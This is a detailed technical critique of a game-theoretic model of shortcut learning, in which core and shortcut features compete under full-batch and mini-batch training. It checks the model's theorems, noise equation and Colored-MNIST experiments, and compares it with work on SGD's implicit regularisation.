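With γ = 0.5 and w1 = 0.02, the core strategy becomes risk-dominant once w2 exceeds about 0.57. With w1 = 0.02 and w2 = 0.4, it is risk-dominant for any γ below about 0.30. As γ approaches zero, any lead for the shortcut makes full-batch training select the core feature. Li and colleagues recognise part of this when they suggest that separating the two features more cleanly could make the core strategy risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, but they leave a detailed analysis of γ to future work.

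The subnetwork assumption fits better the more completely the network separates the two features. But clean separation presumably also means little interference, and the theorem's conclusion fails when there is little interference.

The signs of the interference matter just as much. Orthogonality equally allows the core strategy to strengthen the shortcut subnetwork and the shortcut strategy to weaken the core subnetwork. With those signs, the core strategy in the worked case would need only 17% of the population instead of 57%.

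The payoff table treats examples that follow the shortcut strategy as training only the shortcut subnetwork, but their updates also push on the core subnetwork, with strength γ. Li and colleagues acknowledge this extra push and assume that it does not affect the current step's loss. If it did, b and c would both be zero, because the strategies are orthogonal and an update along one would not change the output of an example following the other. The core strategy would then need a share of d/(a + d), or 33% in the worked case. More generally, the payoff-dominant strategy would always be risk-dominant too, so the conflict between the two that the theorem relies on would disappear.

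### What counts as a player and a mistake

The theorem's population shares weight each example by its remaining error, because an example with a larger error contributes a larger gradient. Li and colleagues call the weighted count an effective number. In the worked case, an example following the core strategy has twice the error of one following the shortcut strategy, so 40% of the examples supply 57% of the weight. Counting mistakes by individual examples would select the core strategy, because leaving all-core takes about 600 mistakes among 1,000 examples and leaving all-shortcut takes about 400. The theorem avoids this by applying the mistakes to the effective number.

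It also assumes that mistakes are equally likely under both strategies. Li and colleagues attribute mistakes to noise in the data. In their account, a network that uses the shortcut must memorise noise to fit the conflicting examples, and if it fails, an example may switch strategy. This explains why examples would leave the shortcut strategy, but not why they would leave the core strategy equally often. As in the coordination game, unequal rates could reverse the outcome. If examples following the core strategy erred with probability ε² instead of ε, the population would settle on the core feature.

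The mistakes must also be extremely rare. In the main text's version of the rule, the better strategy gains only one follower per step. With 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set, and ε = 0.1%, about 60 examples would switch by mistake in each step when the population is at either equilibrium. These mistakes would outweigh the gain of one follower per step, and the population would hover near an even split. For it to stay near all-shortcut, ε would have to be below about 1 in 60,000, unless examples adjust faster than the main text specifies.

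### Selection or a head start

The theorem's conditions are also hard to reconcile with training to zero loss. Because w1 + w2 is at most 1 − β, an example following the shortcut strategy always has a remaining error of at least β, where the error is 1 − w2 − γw1. A network that reaches zero training loss, as Li and colleagues' network did, must therefore break the conditions at some point, unless something the two intensities leave out, such as memorised noise, removes the rest of the error.

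In the worked case, the shortcut stops being risk-dominant fairly early. If every example follows the shortcut strategy, each step adds half as much to w1 as to w2, and the change has happened by the time w2 reaches about 0.56 and w1 about 0.10. The examples' output is then still only 0.61, and their target is 1.

The network would not necessarily switch to the core feature at that point. All-shortcut remains an equilibrium, because a lone example following the core strategy would have a higher loss whenever an update trained the shortcut subnetwork. To leave that equilibrium, nearly half the population would still have to make mistakes at once, which is unlikely in any training run. A simpler explanation in this model is that full-batch training keeps the shortcut because the network learned it first and nothing dislodged it. This explanation does not need stochastic stability and applies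 even where the theorem's conditions fail.

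## The same game with mini-batches

In the full-batch game, an example's payoff depends on the strategies of the whole population. Li and colleagues change only this payoff rule for mini-batch training. At each time step, which is one pass through the data, the training program shuffles the N examples and splits them into N/B batches of B. An example's payoff is the fall in its loss when its own batch updates the network, and updates from other batches don't count. The batches replace the random pairs in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, where the population settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the training game, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the core strategy, as long as a is greater than d.

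### Payoffs after a random deal

Call the examples that follow the core strategy core followers, and the rest shortcut followers. Suppose there are z core followers and batch j receives k_j of them. The probability of a particular set of counts is

C(B, k₁) × C(B, k₂) × … ÷ C(N, z),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the multivariate hypergeometric distribution, which also describes dealing a shuffled pack of cards into equal hands.

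In batch j, a core follower earns (k_j/B)a + (1 − k_j/B)b and a shortcut follower earns (k_j/B)c + (1 − k_j/B)d. Each strategy's overall payoff is the average of what its followers earn per batch, taken over all batches that contain at least one of them. The strategy with the higher overall payoff then gains a follower, and mistakes occur at rate ε as before.

The payoffs in the worked case were a = 1.18, b = −0.59, c = 0.295 and d = 0.59. Li and colleagues give no numerical example for mini-batches either, so the figures in this section come from applying their formulas to these payoffs. The table shows what happens to 24 core followers and 40 shortcut followers in eight batches of eight.

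| How the 24 core followers land | Core payoff | Shortcut payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Three in every batch | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Spread over five batches, none of them full | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Six in each of four batches | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Eight in each of three batches | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Full-batch training would give the payoffs in the first row. The core strategy does better when its followers are in the same batch, because each then gets an update that mostly trains the core subnetwork. If they fill three batches, they get the full payoff of 1.18, as if the whole population followed the core strategy.

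### The proof of Theorem 12

Li and colleagues' Theorem 12 states that with mini-batches, the probability that every example follows the core strategy (all-core) goes to 1 as training time goes to infinity and ε then goes to zero. The theorem requires that B divides N, N is large enough, w1 and w2 are non-negative and add up to at most 1, and a is greater than d at every step. It does not limit how far ahead the shortcut can be.

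Like the proof for full-batch training, this proof works by counting mistakes, but random deals change which mistakes have to be counted. The next step now depends on the deal, so a given mix of strategies no longer leads to one particular equilibrium. Mistakes need to be counted only until some sequence of deals, however unlikely, could complete the move to another equilibrium without further mistakes.

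The first half of the proof concerns leaving all-shortcut. Suppose mistakes have produced z core followers, and the deal packs them into as few batches as possible, say m. All but one of these batches are full and earn a. The last may be nearly empty of core followers, but it earns at least b. The core strategy's payoff is therefore at least

a − (a − b)/m.

A shortcut follower's payoff is at most d, because c is smaller than d. The core strategy's payoff is at least d if m is at least κ = (a − b)/(a − d), and z ≥ κB guarantees this. The same packing works after each new core follower joins, so the population can reach all-core. Leaving all-shortcut therefore takes at most κB mistakes, rounded up.

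In the worked case κ = 1.77/0.59 = 3, so the bound is 24 mistakes for batches of 8 and 384 for batches of 128, whatever the size of the data set. With these payoffs, fewer mistakes are enough (11 and 171, respectively), because core followers that occupy two batches win once the batches are about two-thirds full on average.

To see how many mistakes it takes to leave all-core, suppose L examples have switched to the shortcut by mistake. The worst deal for the core strategy leaves core followers in every batch, so every batch counts in the average. The core strategy's payoff is then (1 − L/N)a + (L/N)b, which is still at least d if L is at most N/κ. Every deal favours the core strategy up to that point, so leaving all-core takes more than N/κ mistakes, a number that grows with the data set.

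| Mistakes needed with 64,000 examples | To leave all-shortcut | To leave all-core |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 36,572 | 27,429 |
| Batches of 128 | at most 384 | at least 21,334 |
| Batches of 8 | at most 24 | at least 21,334 |

In full-batch training, both numbers grow in proportion to N. Mini-batches make the first number independent of N, so the selected state changes from all-shortcut to all-core.

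The paper's condition on N contains a mistake. In the worked case, it requires N to be at least 6B, or 48 examples for batches of 8. The derivation assumes that the L shortcut followers fill as many whole batches as they can, but the worst deal spreads them out. With 48 examples, 24 on each side and four from each side in every batch, the core strategy earns 0.295 and the shortcut earns 0.4425, so the claim that every deal favours the core strategy is false for N = 48. The argument holds if N is at least κ²B, which in this case is 9B, or 72 examples. The conclusion for large data sets is unaffected.

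The theorem predicts the same long-run state for any batch size below this limit. With 60,000 examples and κ = 3, batches of 8 and batches of 6,000 both lead to the all-core state. If smaller batches favour the core feature more in practice, stochastic stability can't explain the difference, but the time the population takes to reach that state might.

### How much luck the proof needs

The proof requires only that a lucky deal be possible, however rarely it occurs. With 64 examples, 24 of them core followers, and batches of 8, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to place the core followers. In 56 of these, they fill exactly three batches, so the fully sorted deal that the proof uses has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

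The core strategy wins whenever a deal puts its 24 followers into four batches or fewer, which happens with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. But each win adds only one follower. Ordinary deals start to favour the core strategy at about 37 followers, so unless further mistakes add followers, it must win 13 more deals than it loses. The chance that it wins all of the next 13 deals is less than 1 in 10⁵⁶.

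Most deals leave the payoffs exactly as they are in full-batch training. A follower's payoff rises or falls in proportion to k_j, so the increases and decreases cancel in the average over batches. This holds however unevenly the deal mixes the two kinds of follower, as long as every batch contains both.

Batches with no core followers are rare at common batch sizes. Suppose 10% of 64,000 examples are core followers and the batch size is 128. The probability that a given batch has none is about 1.4 in a million. With 500 batches per pass, such a batch appears about once in 1,400 passes, and a single one barely moves the average. Near the tipping point of 57%, the probability is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. The mini-batch game is therefore almost the same as the full-batch game over most of the range between the two equilibria.

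With batches of two and a large data set, many batches in every pass contain only one kind of follower, and the tipping point falls to about 39%. The core strategy is then better at an even split, so it needs no exceptional luck. With batches of four, the tipping point is back up to about 56%.

The number of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to leave all-shortcut. With 64,000 examples in batches of 8 and ε = 0.1%, a single pass from all-shortcut produces about 64 mistakes, well above the bound of 24. These 64 core followers would typically land in 64 different batches. They would earn more than the shortcut followers only if they landed in 12 or fewer batches, which has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

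### Waiting for both luck and mistakes

When mistakes are rarer, the luck of the deal has more effect on the outcome, but the wait is longer. With 64 examples and 24 core followers, a losing deal removes one follower, so two simultaneous mistakes towards the core feature produce a net gain of one. At ε = 1%, this is far more likely than a winning deal. A winning deal becomes the more likely way to gain a core follower only when ε is below about 2 in a million.

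At that rate, the population barely changes. No deal can favour the core strategy until at least 6 of the 64 examples follow it, and six simultaneous mistakes would occur about once in 2 × 10²⁶ passes, while a training run lasts perhaps a few hundred. Mistakes frequent enough to matter within that time would move the population far more than lucky deals do, and with ordinary deals the tipping point is the same as in full-batch training.

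The theorem hides this problem by taking time to infinity before taking ε to zero, so even a deal with odds of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ eventually occurs. Li and colleagues' supporting lemma on changing payoffs also bounds the time to converge. The bound grows roughly as 1/ε raised to the number of mistakes needed to leave the losing equilibrium, so the waiting time becomes infinite as ε goes to zero, the same limit in which the prediction becomes exact.

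Lucky matches can also be too rare to matter in the random-pairs model. Miękisz points out that adding players has the same effect as adding rounds of matching, since both reduce the noise from random meetings. Larger batches similarly reduce noise in training, because each update uses more examples.

Robson and Vega-Redondo's population moved quickly because its groups were pairs and everyone could switch at once, neither of which is true in the training game. Even if every example copied the winning strategy after one deal, batches of 128 would rule out a quick escape from all-shortcut. About 86 core followers would have to land in the same batch, with almost none in the others, but at ε = 1% the average batch would contain only one or two.

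The game still gives an exact reason why the two ways of averaging can select different states. When payoffs are averaged over everyone, a minority's payoff depends only on its size, but averaging within small groups makes it also depend on whether the minority's members happen to meet. A fixed number of them can then be enough to take over a population of any size. However, the calculations above make it very unlikely that ordinary mini-batch training escapes a shortcut this way.

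### What happens outside the batch

The game also leaves out most of what mini-batch training does to an example. In an economic model, a player earns nothing from a game between two other people. In a network, all examples share the same weights, so each batch's update changes the loss on every example, including those outside the batch. With 64,000 examples and batches of 8, one pass makes 8,000 updates, but an example's payoff in the game counts only the update from its own batch.

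Counting all the updates in a pass would remove the difference between the games when the steps are small. The gradient sums of the N/B batches add up to the full-batch sum, so to a first approximation the total change in an example's loss over a pass does not depend on how the examples are split into batches. Li and colleagues assume that w1 and w2 barely change within a pass, which is when this approximation works. To keep the difference, one would have to argue that an example's strategy responds specifically to the update it took part in, and Li and colleagues do not argue this.

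In evolutionary biology, *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) shows that random payoffs can be replaced by fixed ones under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly influence who reproduces. A small learning rate plausibly has a similar effect in training, because no single lucky batch then changes the model much.

The tipping point also depends on how the game averages payoffs. Li and colleagues' formula gives every batch equal weight, so a batch with one core follower counts as much as a batch with eight. Averaging over examples instead would give more weight to batches with more core followers. This would lower the ordinary tipping point from 57% to 53% with batches of 8, and to 48% with batches of 4. Small batches would then help the core strategy without unusual luck, because an example's own gradient makes up more of the update it receives. The effect almost vanishes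 with batches of 128.

Random meetings can even favour the inefficient strategy if followers respond to payoffs differently. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) models a population of 100 in which a set number of random pairs play a coordination game before one individual is chosen to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its payoff. With many pairings between reproductions, the tipping point was near 49%. Fewer pairings moved it in favour of the inefficient strategy, and with only one pairing the population moved only towards that strategy.

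The mixed pairs explain this result. When only one pair plays and both members use the same strategy, one of them reproduces whether the payoff is large or small, so being payoff-dominant gives no advantage. In a mixed pair, the inefficient strategy earned 0.8 and the efficient one 0.01. In the training game, the shortcut also earns more than the core strategy in a mixed pair, 0.295 against −0.59. The reproduction rule can't be applied directly to the training game because some payoffs are negative, but the comparison suggests that Theorem 12 depends on how examples switch strategy as well as on the random batches.

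### The authors' caveats

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their deal only approximates mini-batch training, because it uses effective examples, weighted by their remaining error, while real batches contain a fixed number of actual examples. In the worked case, a real batch with four followers of each kind would count as two-thirds core after this weighting.

They also warn that the core strategy's advantage may shrink during training. The network can keep reducing its followers' loss by fitting noise, even if it has not fully learned the core feature, and a smaller remaining error means a smaller payoff.

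The payoff formulas produce the same problem without any noise, since whichever strategy is winning soon loses its advantage. Suppose the population has reached all-core in the worked case, with w1 = 0.02 and w2 = 0.4. Each update strengthens the core subnetwork and weakens the shortcut subnetwork by half that amount. When w1 has risen to about 0.49 and w2 has fallen to about 0.16, a and d are equal, but the core followers' output is only 0.41 and their target is 1. If training continues in the same direction, the shortcut becomes both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the theorem no longer applies.

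The theorem is also hard to apply early in training. If w1 and w2 are both 0.02, a is 0.99 and d is 0.97, which makes κ about 74. With batches of 128, the proof then requires a data set of about 706,000 examples, more than eleven times the size of MNIST's training set. The theorem is therefore most useful in a middle period, while the shortcut is still clearly ahead of the core subnetwork.

In this game, the more the network has learned the shortcut, the fewer mistakes it takes to leave it. If w2 rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the shortcut followers have less error left, κ falls from 3 to about 2.2, and the bound for batches of 8 falls from 24 mistakes to 18. This is nearly the reverse of Li and colleagues' other warning, that early shortcut learning may be irreversible because a network that has gone far in that direction has difficulty returning. Their warning is plausible, but the irreversibility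 would have to come from something the payoff table omits.

### Suggested remedies

The paper connects its game to existing methods for reducing shortcut learning. One group of methods increases the effective number of core followers, which moves the game's population closer to the tipping point. A researcher can add altered copies of training images or write counterfactual examples, in which a small edit changes the correct label. Giving hard examples more weight in the loss has a similar effect.

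A second group of methods is meant to separate the representations of the two features, which should reduce the interference γ. Both approaches have drawbacks. According to *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), weighting methods often require training an additional, deliberately biased model to find the conflicting examples, and methods that separate features can need many contrasting samples.

Third, Li and colleagues suggest widening the gap between a and d, for example with ETF-Debias, the method from *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*. It gives the network a ready-made representation of the shortcut, built from directions with equal angles between them. Li and colleagues interpret this as allowing the network to detect earlier that the shortcut is misleading and start using the core feature sooner.

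This works only if someone can specify the shortcut in advance. Otherwise the network has to discover the shortcut by learning it. Learning the shortcut raises both the payoff to the core strategy and the risk of irreversibility. Li and colleagues leave this trade-off to future research.

None of these remedies involves the batch size, and their success would not show that the game describes training correctly. Extra weight on conflicting examples, for instance, directly increases the part of the gradient that pushes against the shortcut, as the linear classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues shows. A test of the game would have to change the gradient noise without changing the average gradient.

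## The noise equation and the Colored-MNIST test

The two theorems about the game describe where the population ends up after unlimited time. Li and colleagues also wrote a continuous version of the game to follow the two subnetworks through a single training run. In this version, batch noise is a random jitter of adjustable size. They proved a theorem about this version, simulated it, and compared full-batch with mini-batch training in a small network.

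### Three coupled equations

The equations track the training intensities w1 (core) and w2 (shortcut) and the share α of examples that follow the core strategy. They use the payoffs a and d from the game, which are also the remaining errors of core followers and shortcut followers.

- dw1 = [αa + (1 − α)γd] e^(−τt) dt
- dw2 = [(1 − α)d − αγa] e^(−τt) dt
- dα = [αa − (1 − α)γa − αγd − (1 − α)d] dt + σ dW

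In the first two equations, each group contributes to the change in the weights in proportion to its size and its remaining error. The bracket in the third is the core strategy's average payoff minus the shortcut's, so the strategy with the higher average payoff becomes more common. W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Over a short time t, the noise alone moves α by about σ√t, and reflecting barriers keep α between 0 and 1.

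The constant σ stands for optimisation noise, the randomness that comes from the batches, and τ stands for noise in the data. Li and colleagues argue that as a network gets better at memorising noise, the real features have less influence on its updates, so the factor e^(−τt) gradually freezes both subnetworks. However long training lasts, the weights get no more training than they would in 1/τ units of time at full speed, which is 3.3 units for τ = 0.3 and 1.25 for τ = 0.8.

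Li and colleagues apply the noise only to α and treat σ as a free constant, without deriving it from the learning rate η or the batch size B. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sets out the standard noise equation for SGD, in which the noise acts on the weights themselves. Its strength is proportional to √(η/B) and changes as the weights change. If σ scaled as √(η/B), lowering it from 0.4 to 0.1 at a fixed learning rate would take batches 16 times as large.

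The mini-batch game doesn't give a value for σ either. With batches of 128, most deals leave the payoffs exactly as they are in full-batch training, so they would add no noise over most of the range of α.

The equation for α also differs from the standard replicator equation, which models how strategies spread in a large population. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2005), in *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, discuss a version with constant noise and reflecting barriers. That version multiplies the payoff difference by α(1 − α), so a strategy with few followers grows or shrinks slowly. Li and colleagues leave this factor out, which makes the pull back towards all-shortcut much stronger when core followers are rare.

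### Data noise as a brake on training

The effect of τ is easiest to see with α fixed. The first two equations then have an exact solution. Apart from the freezing, the core followers' error a shrinks at the rate α(1 + γ²) and the shortcut followers' error d at the rate (1 − α)(1 + γ²). Neither group's updates affect the other's error, because the two strategies are orthogonal. But the equation for α still contains the cross-payoffs −γa and γd, so the model is not entirely self-consistent.

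Without freezing, both errors go to zero for any α strictly between 0 and 1. The intensities end at

w1 = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ²) and w2 = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²).

With γ = 0.5, these are 1.2 and 0.4. The core subnetwork therefore ends with the higher value, by the same amount whether 1% or 99% of examples follow the core strategy. This result depends on the assumed signs of the interference. If the core strategy strengthened the shortcut subnetwork and the shortcut strategy weakened the core subnetwork, the two values would swap and the shortcut subnetwork would always end with the higher one.

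Freezing can stop the process before the core subnetwork catches up. The table starts from the worked case (w1 = 0.02, w2 = 0.4 and γ = 0.5), which has the same starting weights as Li and colleagues' simulations. It gives the shortcut's final lead, w2 − w1, calculated from the exact solution. A negative number means the core subnetwork finishes ahead.

| Fixed share of core followers | No freezing | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 |
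|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 20% | −0.80 | −0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.26 |

In the simulations, with σ = 0.4, the core subnetwork overtook the shortcut at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.8. The 20% row shows the same outcomes without optimisation noise, so the difference between the two τ values mostly reflects how much time the core subnetwork had to catch up.

The first half of Li and colleagues' Theorem 13 generalizes this. For a fixed α, the shortcut's final lead does not decrease as τ rises if τ is above a critical value and w2 starts at (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²) or higher. A w2 start of 0.4 is high enough only if γ is at least 0.5.

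Even then, the claim has an exception when core followers are rare. With a fixed share of 10%, the shortcut's lead is still growing at the start of training, so very early freezing limits it. As τ increases, the final lead peaks at 0.396 when τ is about 2.5, then falls towards 0.380, its value at the start of training. The error is small, and in this example the claim holds for any share above about 14%.

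An independent experiment supports the idea that memorised noise protects a shortcut. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained a classifier on artificial data in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and had a scale of s = 5. When the inputs had no random features of their own, the classifier first learned the shortcut, then moved to the core feature to fit the examples where the shortcut and label disagreed. When each input also had random features, the classifier used them to memorise those examples and never moved to the core feature.

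Bayat and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear classifiers, in a setting adapted from Puli and colleagues. In their account, learning stops because memorisation has removed the loss. This is a little different from the noise equation, where the factor e^(−τt) follows a fixed schedule and stops learning even if the errors a and d are still large.

### Optimisation noise pulls the share towards one half

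To isolate the effect of σ, hold the weights fixed and let α fluctuate. Li and colleagues show that the long-run probability density of α is then proportional to

exp(2G(α)/σ²),

where G(α) is the integral of the payoff difference from 0 to α. In a coordination game this density has a peak at each end, at all-shortcut and at all-core. The higher peak is at all-core if G(1) is positive and at all-shortcut if it is negative. Working out the integral gives

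2G(1) = (1 − γ)a − (1 + γ)d.

This is positive exactly when the core strategy is risk-dominant. As σ goes to zero, the population therefore concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium, as in the full-batch game. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok describe an earlier proof of the same result for the equation with the extra factor α(1 − α).

As σ grows, the density flattens and the average share moves towards one half, whether it started above or below it. The next table shows this for the weights at the start of the simulations. The shortcut is risk-dominant when γ = 0.5, and the core strategy is risk-dominant when γ = 0.2.

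| Average share of core followers | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.4% | 24% | 47% |
| γ = 0.2 | 99.5% | 62% | 51% |

Noise thus helps the core feature only if the shortcut was favoured without it. If the core feature was favoured, noise does harm.

The second half of Theorem 13 states that the shortcut's expected final lead does not increase as σ rises if (1 + γ)d < (1 − γ)a. That condition makes G(1) positive, in which case noise lowers the core share. But the proof states that G(1) is negative, which requires the opposite inequality. With the inequality reversed, the proof's claim about the average share is correct.

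The proof is still incomplete after the inequality is reversed. The argument compares two noise levels at the same weights, but over a training run different noise levels lead to different weights. It also assumes that α has settled into its long-run distribution at every moment, although the weights may change faster than α can settle. Finally, the corrected condition has to hold throughout training, but in the worked case it fails once w2 passes about 0.57 if w1 is still near its starting value.

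A more basic mismatch is that the noise equation, at fixed weights, can't reproduce the mini-batch theorem's result that random batches make all-core the long-run state even if the shortcut is risk-dominant. In the noise equation, if the shortcut is risk-dominant, no value of σ brings the average share of core followers above one half. The two models therefore represent the effect of mini-batches differently, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

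### Why the simulated population leaves the shortcut

In simulations with τ = 0.3, the core strategy nevertheless gradually came to dominate when σ was 0.4, and the network eventually began to "forget" the shortcut subnetwork. When σ was 0.1, the share of core followers quickly fell towards zero and the shortcut subnetwork kept growing. Li and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the core strategy is the stochastically stable one.

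A different explanation fits their equations better. As in the full-batch game, training while the whole population follows the shortcut reduces the shortcut followers' error d until the core strategy becomes risk-dominant, but it still takes a perturbation to move the population off the shortcut. With γ = 0.5, the tipping point falls from 57% of the population to 33%.

How long that push takes to arrive depends very strongly on σ. Once d is close to zero, the equation implies that a population at all-shortcut takes about 3 units of time to get well past the tipping point when σ = 0.4, and tens of millions when σ = 0.1. The weights get the equivalent of only 3.3 units of training at τ = 0.3, so the population can escape while there is still time to train the core subnetwork if σ is 0.4, but not if it is 0.1.

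This mechanism is more promising than the lucky deals in the mini-batch game because it can work within a training run. The shortcut followers fit their labels, which makes the shortcut easier to leave, and moderate noise can then move training away from it. But this still takes a lot of noise. At σ = 0.4, the noise alone would move about 40% of all examples from one strategy to the other in one unit of time, and Li and colleagues give no reason to expect real batches to have an effect of that size.

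The outcome also depends on how the noise behaves near the ends of the range. In the model of *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, a population playing a coordination game almost certainly settles on one of the equilibria. Under a condition on the payoffs, a population that starts close enough to an equilibrium very probably settles there. A network that starts out relying heavily on the shortcut might then keep relying on it.

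### Two training runs on Colored-MNIST

Li and colleagues directly compared full-batch training with training on mini-batches of 128, using a fully connected network on Colored-MNIST with Gaussian noise of level 0.1 added to the pixels. Both methods fitted the training set perfectly. On test images, the full-batch network scored 97.10% and the mini-batch network 98.06%.

They conclude that the noise of mini-batch training "effectively alleviates shortcut bias". However, the test images had the same colour correlation as the training images, so the two accuracies do not directly measure reliance on colour. A network's extra errors would suggest that it used colour if they were on the conflicting images, but not if they were on badly written digits in the usual colour.

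The accuracies do limit how far either network could have relied on colour. If colour conflicts with the digit in 10% of the test images, a network that used colour alone would score about 90%. On the same assumption, the full-batch network's 2.90% error rate means that it got at most 29% of the conflicting images wrong, and the mini-batch network got at most about 19% wrong. Both networks therefore classified most of the conflicting images by digit, and full-batch training did not leave the network as dependent on colour as the all-shortcut state suggests.

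Higher ordinary accuracy may still be a modest sign of less reliance on the shortcut. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained many three-layer networks on Colored-MNIST until they fitted the training set perfectly, then tested them on the original distribution and on images where colour was less closely tied to the label. Networks that did better on the original distribution also did better on the changed one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were wrong. Li and colleagues' labels are clean, which supports their reading, although Sanyal and colleagues did not study noise in the pixels.

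As further evidence, Li and colleagues plotted the images' output gradients along the two directions in which the gradients vary most. The gradients separated by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after mini-batch training.

This difference between the two networks is real, but it does not measure how they classify images. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel value times a signal passed back from the output. If the images store red and green in separate channels, as is usual, a red digit has almost nothing in the green channel. Red and green images then give different first-layer gradients, even in a network whose output ignores colour.

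The gradients were also separated by colour before training. Full-batch training may have preserved this separation simply because it changed the network less. For the same number of passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images, batches of 128 give 469 updates for every full-batch update, so the comparison may confound the effect of noise with the effect of more updates.

The paper doesn't settle this, because it reports some of the relevant details and omits others.

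| Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|
| Type of network and data set | Learning rate for each run |
| Input noise of 0.1 | Number of updates in each run |
| Batch size of 128 against full batch | Number of random seeds, or the spread between them |
| Training accuracy, training loss and ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy on conflicting images for these two runs |

The missing seeds matter because the gap is less than one percentage point, or 96 images if Li and colleagues used all 10,000 in MNIST's standard test set. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test images, but a different random starting point could change either network's score.

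### Shortcut bias at several batch sizes

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured reliance on colour more directly. They plotted shortcut bias, the error rate on conflicting images, against the strength of the input noise for several batch sizes. The bias rose with input noise and fell with smaller batches. On clean images, the networks learned colour quickly, but the digit later became dominant. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead strengthened the shortcut.

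The rise with input noise agrees with the role of τ, but the noise equation isn't the only explanation. Li and colleagues also prove that a pattern in a table of similarities between examples is effectively lost if it is no stronger than the noise in the table. For a stronger pattern, the squared overlap between the original and the recovered pattern is 1 − (noise/strength)². A shortcut twice as strong as the noise would have a squared overlap of 75%, while a core feature only 1.1 times as strong would have 17%. Noise could therefore hide the core feature at the start of training, before the network has memorised anything. The proof adds noise to the table, not to the images, so it applies to the experiment only loosely.

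The fall with smaller batches is the paper's best evidence for an effect of optimisation noise, because it was measured on images where colour and digit disagree. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* separately reports less reliance on shortcuts with smaller batches, and no such benefit from full-batch gradient descent. But Li and colleagues don't report the number of updates for these runs either, so the plot supports the claim that small batches reduced shortcut bias in this setting but doesn't establish that noise was the cause or that it worked through a competition between strategies.

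## A hidden penalty on disagreement between batches

The mini-batch game and the noise equation both depend on chance, either an unusual draw of examples or a random push at the right moment. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the average path of training, and argues that small batches bend it away from the shortcut, while full-batch training may bend it towards the shortcut.

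The average path depends on the batches because each update moves the parameters before the program computes the next gradient. One objection to the mini-batch game was that, over one pass through the data, the batches' gradient sums add up to the full-batch sum. This is exact only if the parameters stay fixed during the pass. Their movement adds a correction proportional to η², which on average favours parameters at which the batch gradients are small.

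The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a simpler intuition. Suppose some of the dogs in a data set are huskies in snow, and no other animal appears in snow. A batch without a snowy husky does not reinforce the link between snow and dogs, so if the learning rate is large enough, each such batch moves the network away from that link. This explanation is incomplete, because batches with more than their share of snowy huskies reinforce the link more strongly. To a first approximation the two effects cancel, so any lasting difference must come from the η² correction.

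### What finite steps add to the loss

Gradient descent approximates gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously and follow the gradient at every instant. A GD step instead uses the gradient from its starting point all the way. According to Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Barrett and Dherin had shown that small GD steps stay close to the gradient flow of a modified loss,

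L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where L is the ordinary training loss and ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the full gradient.

The extra term comes from comparing one GD step with the flow. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. In a time η, the flow moves the parameters by about −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, while a GD step moves them by −η∇L. Adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the flow's loss cancels the difference. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so in a time η the added term moves the parameters by about −(η²/2)H∇L.

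For example, if L = θ²/2 and η = 0.1, a GD step multiplies θ by 0.9. Gradient flow on L multiplies it by 0.9048 in the same time, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003.

Smith and colleagues extended this to mini-batches. Suppose a pass consists of two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ and second-derivative matrices H₁ and H₂. If batch 1 goes first, its update changes batch 2's gradient by −ηH₂g₁, which adds η²H₂g₁ to the total movement. The opposite order adds η²H₁g₂. The average over the two orders is (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂).

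Gradient flow over the same time would add (η²/2)(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂), which also contains H₁g₁ and H₂g₂. Those two terms are missing from SGD because a batch's update cannot affect the gradient that produced it. A penalty on the squared length of each batch gradient accounts for their absence. With any number of batches, the modified loss for SGD is

L + (η/4) × (average of ‖batch gradient‖²).

The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the batch gradients' average squared distance from it. SGD therefore has the same penalty as GD plus η/4 times the variance of the gradients between batches. This is implicit regularisation, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the stated loss. Smith and colleagues proved that when batches are small and the examples' gradients differ enough, the expected size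 of the whole SGD penalty is proportional to η/B, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it about the same.

The result describes the average over all orders of the batches, and a single run can deviate from it. Smith and colleagues give one schedule that removes the deviation at this level of approximation, in which one pass through the batches is followed by a second pass in reverse order.

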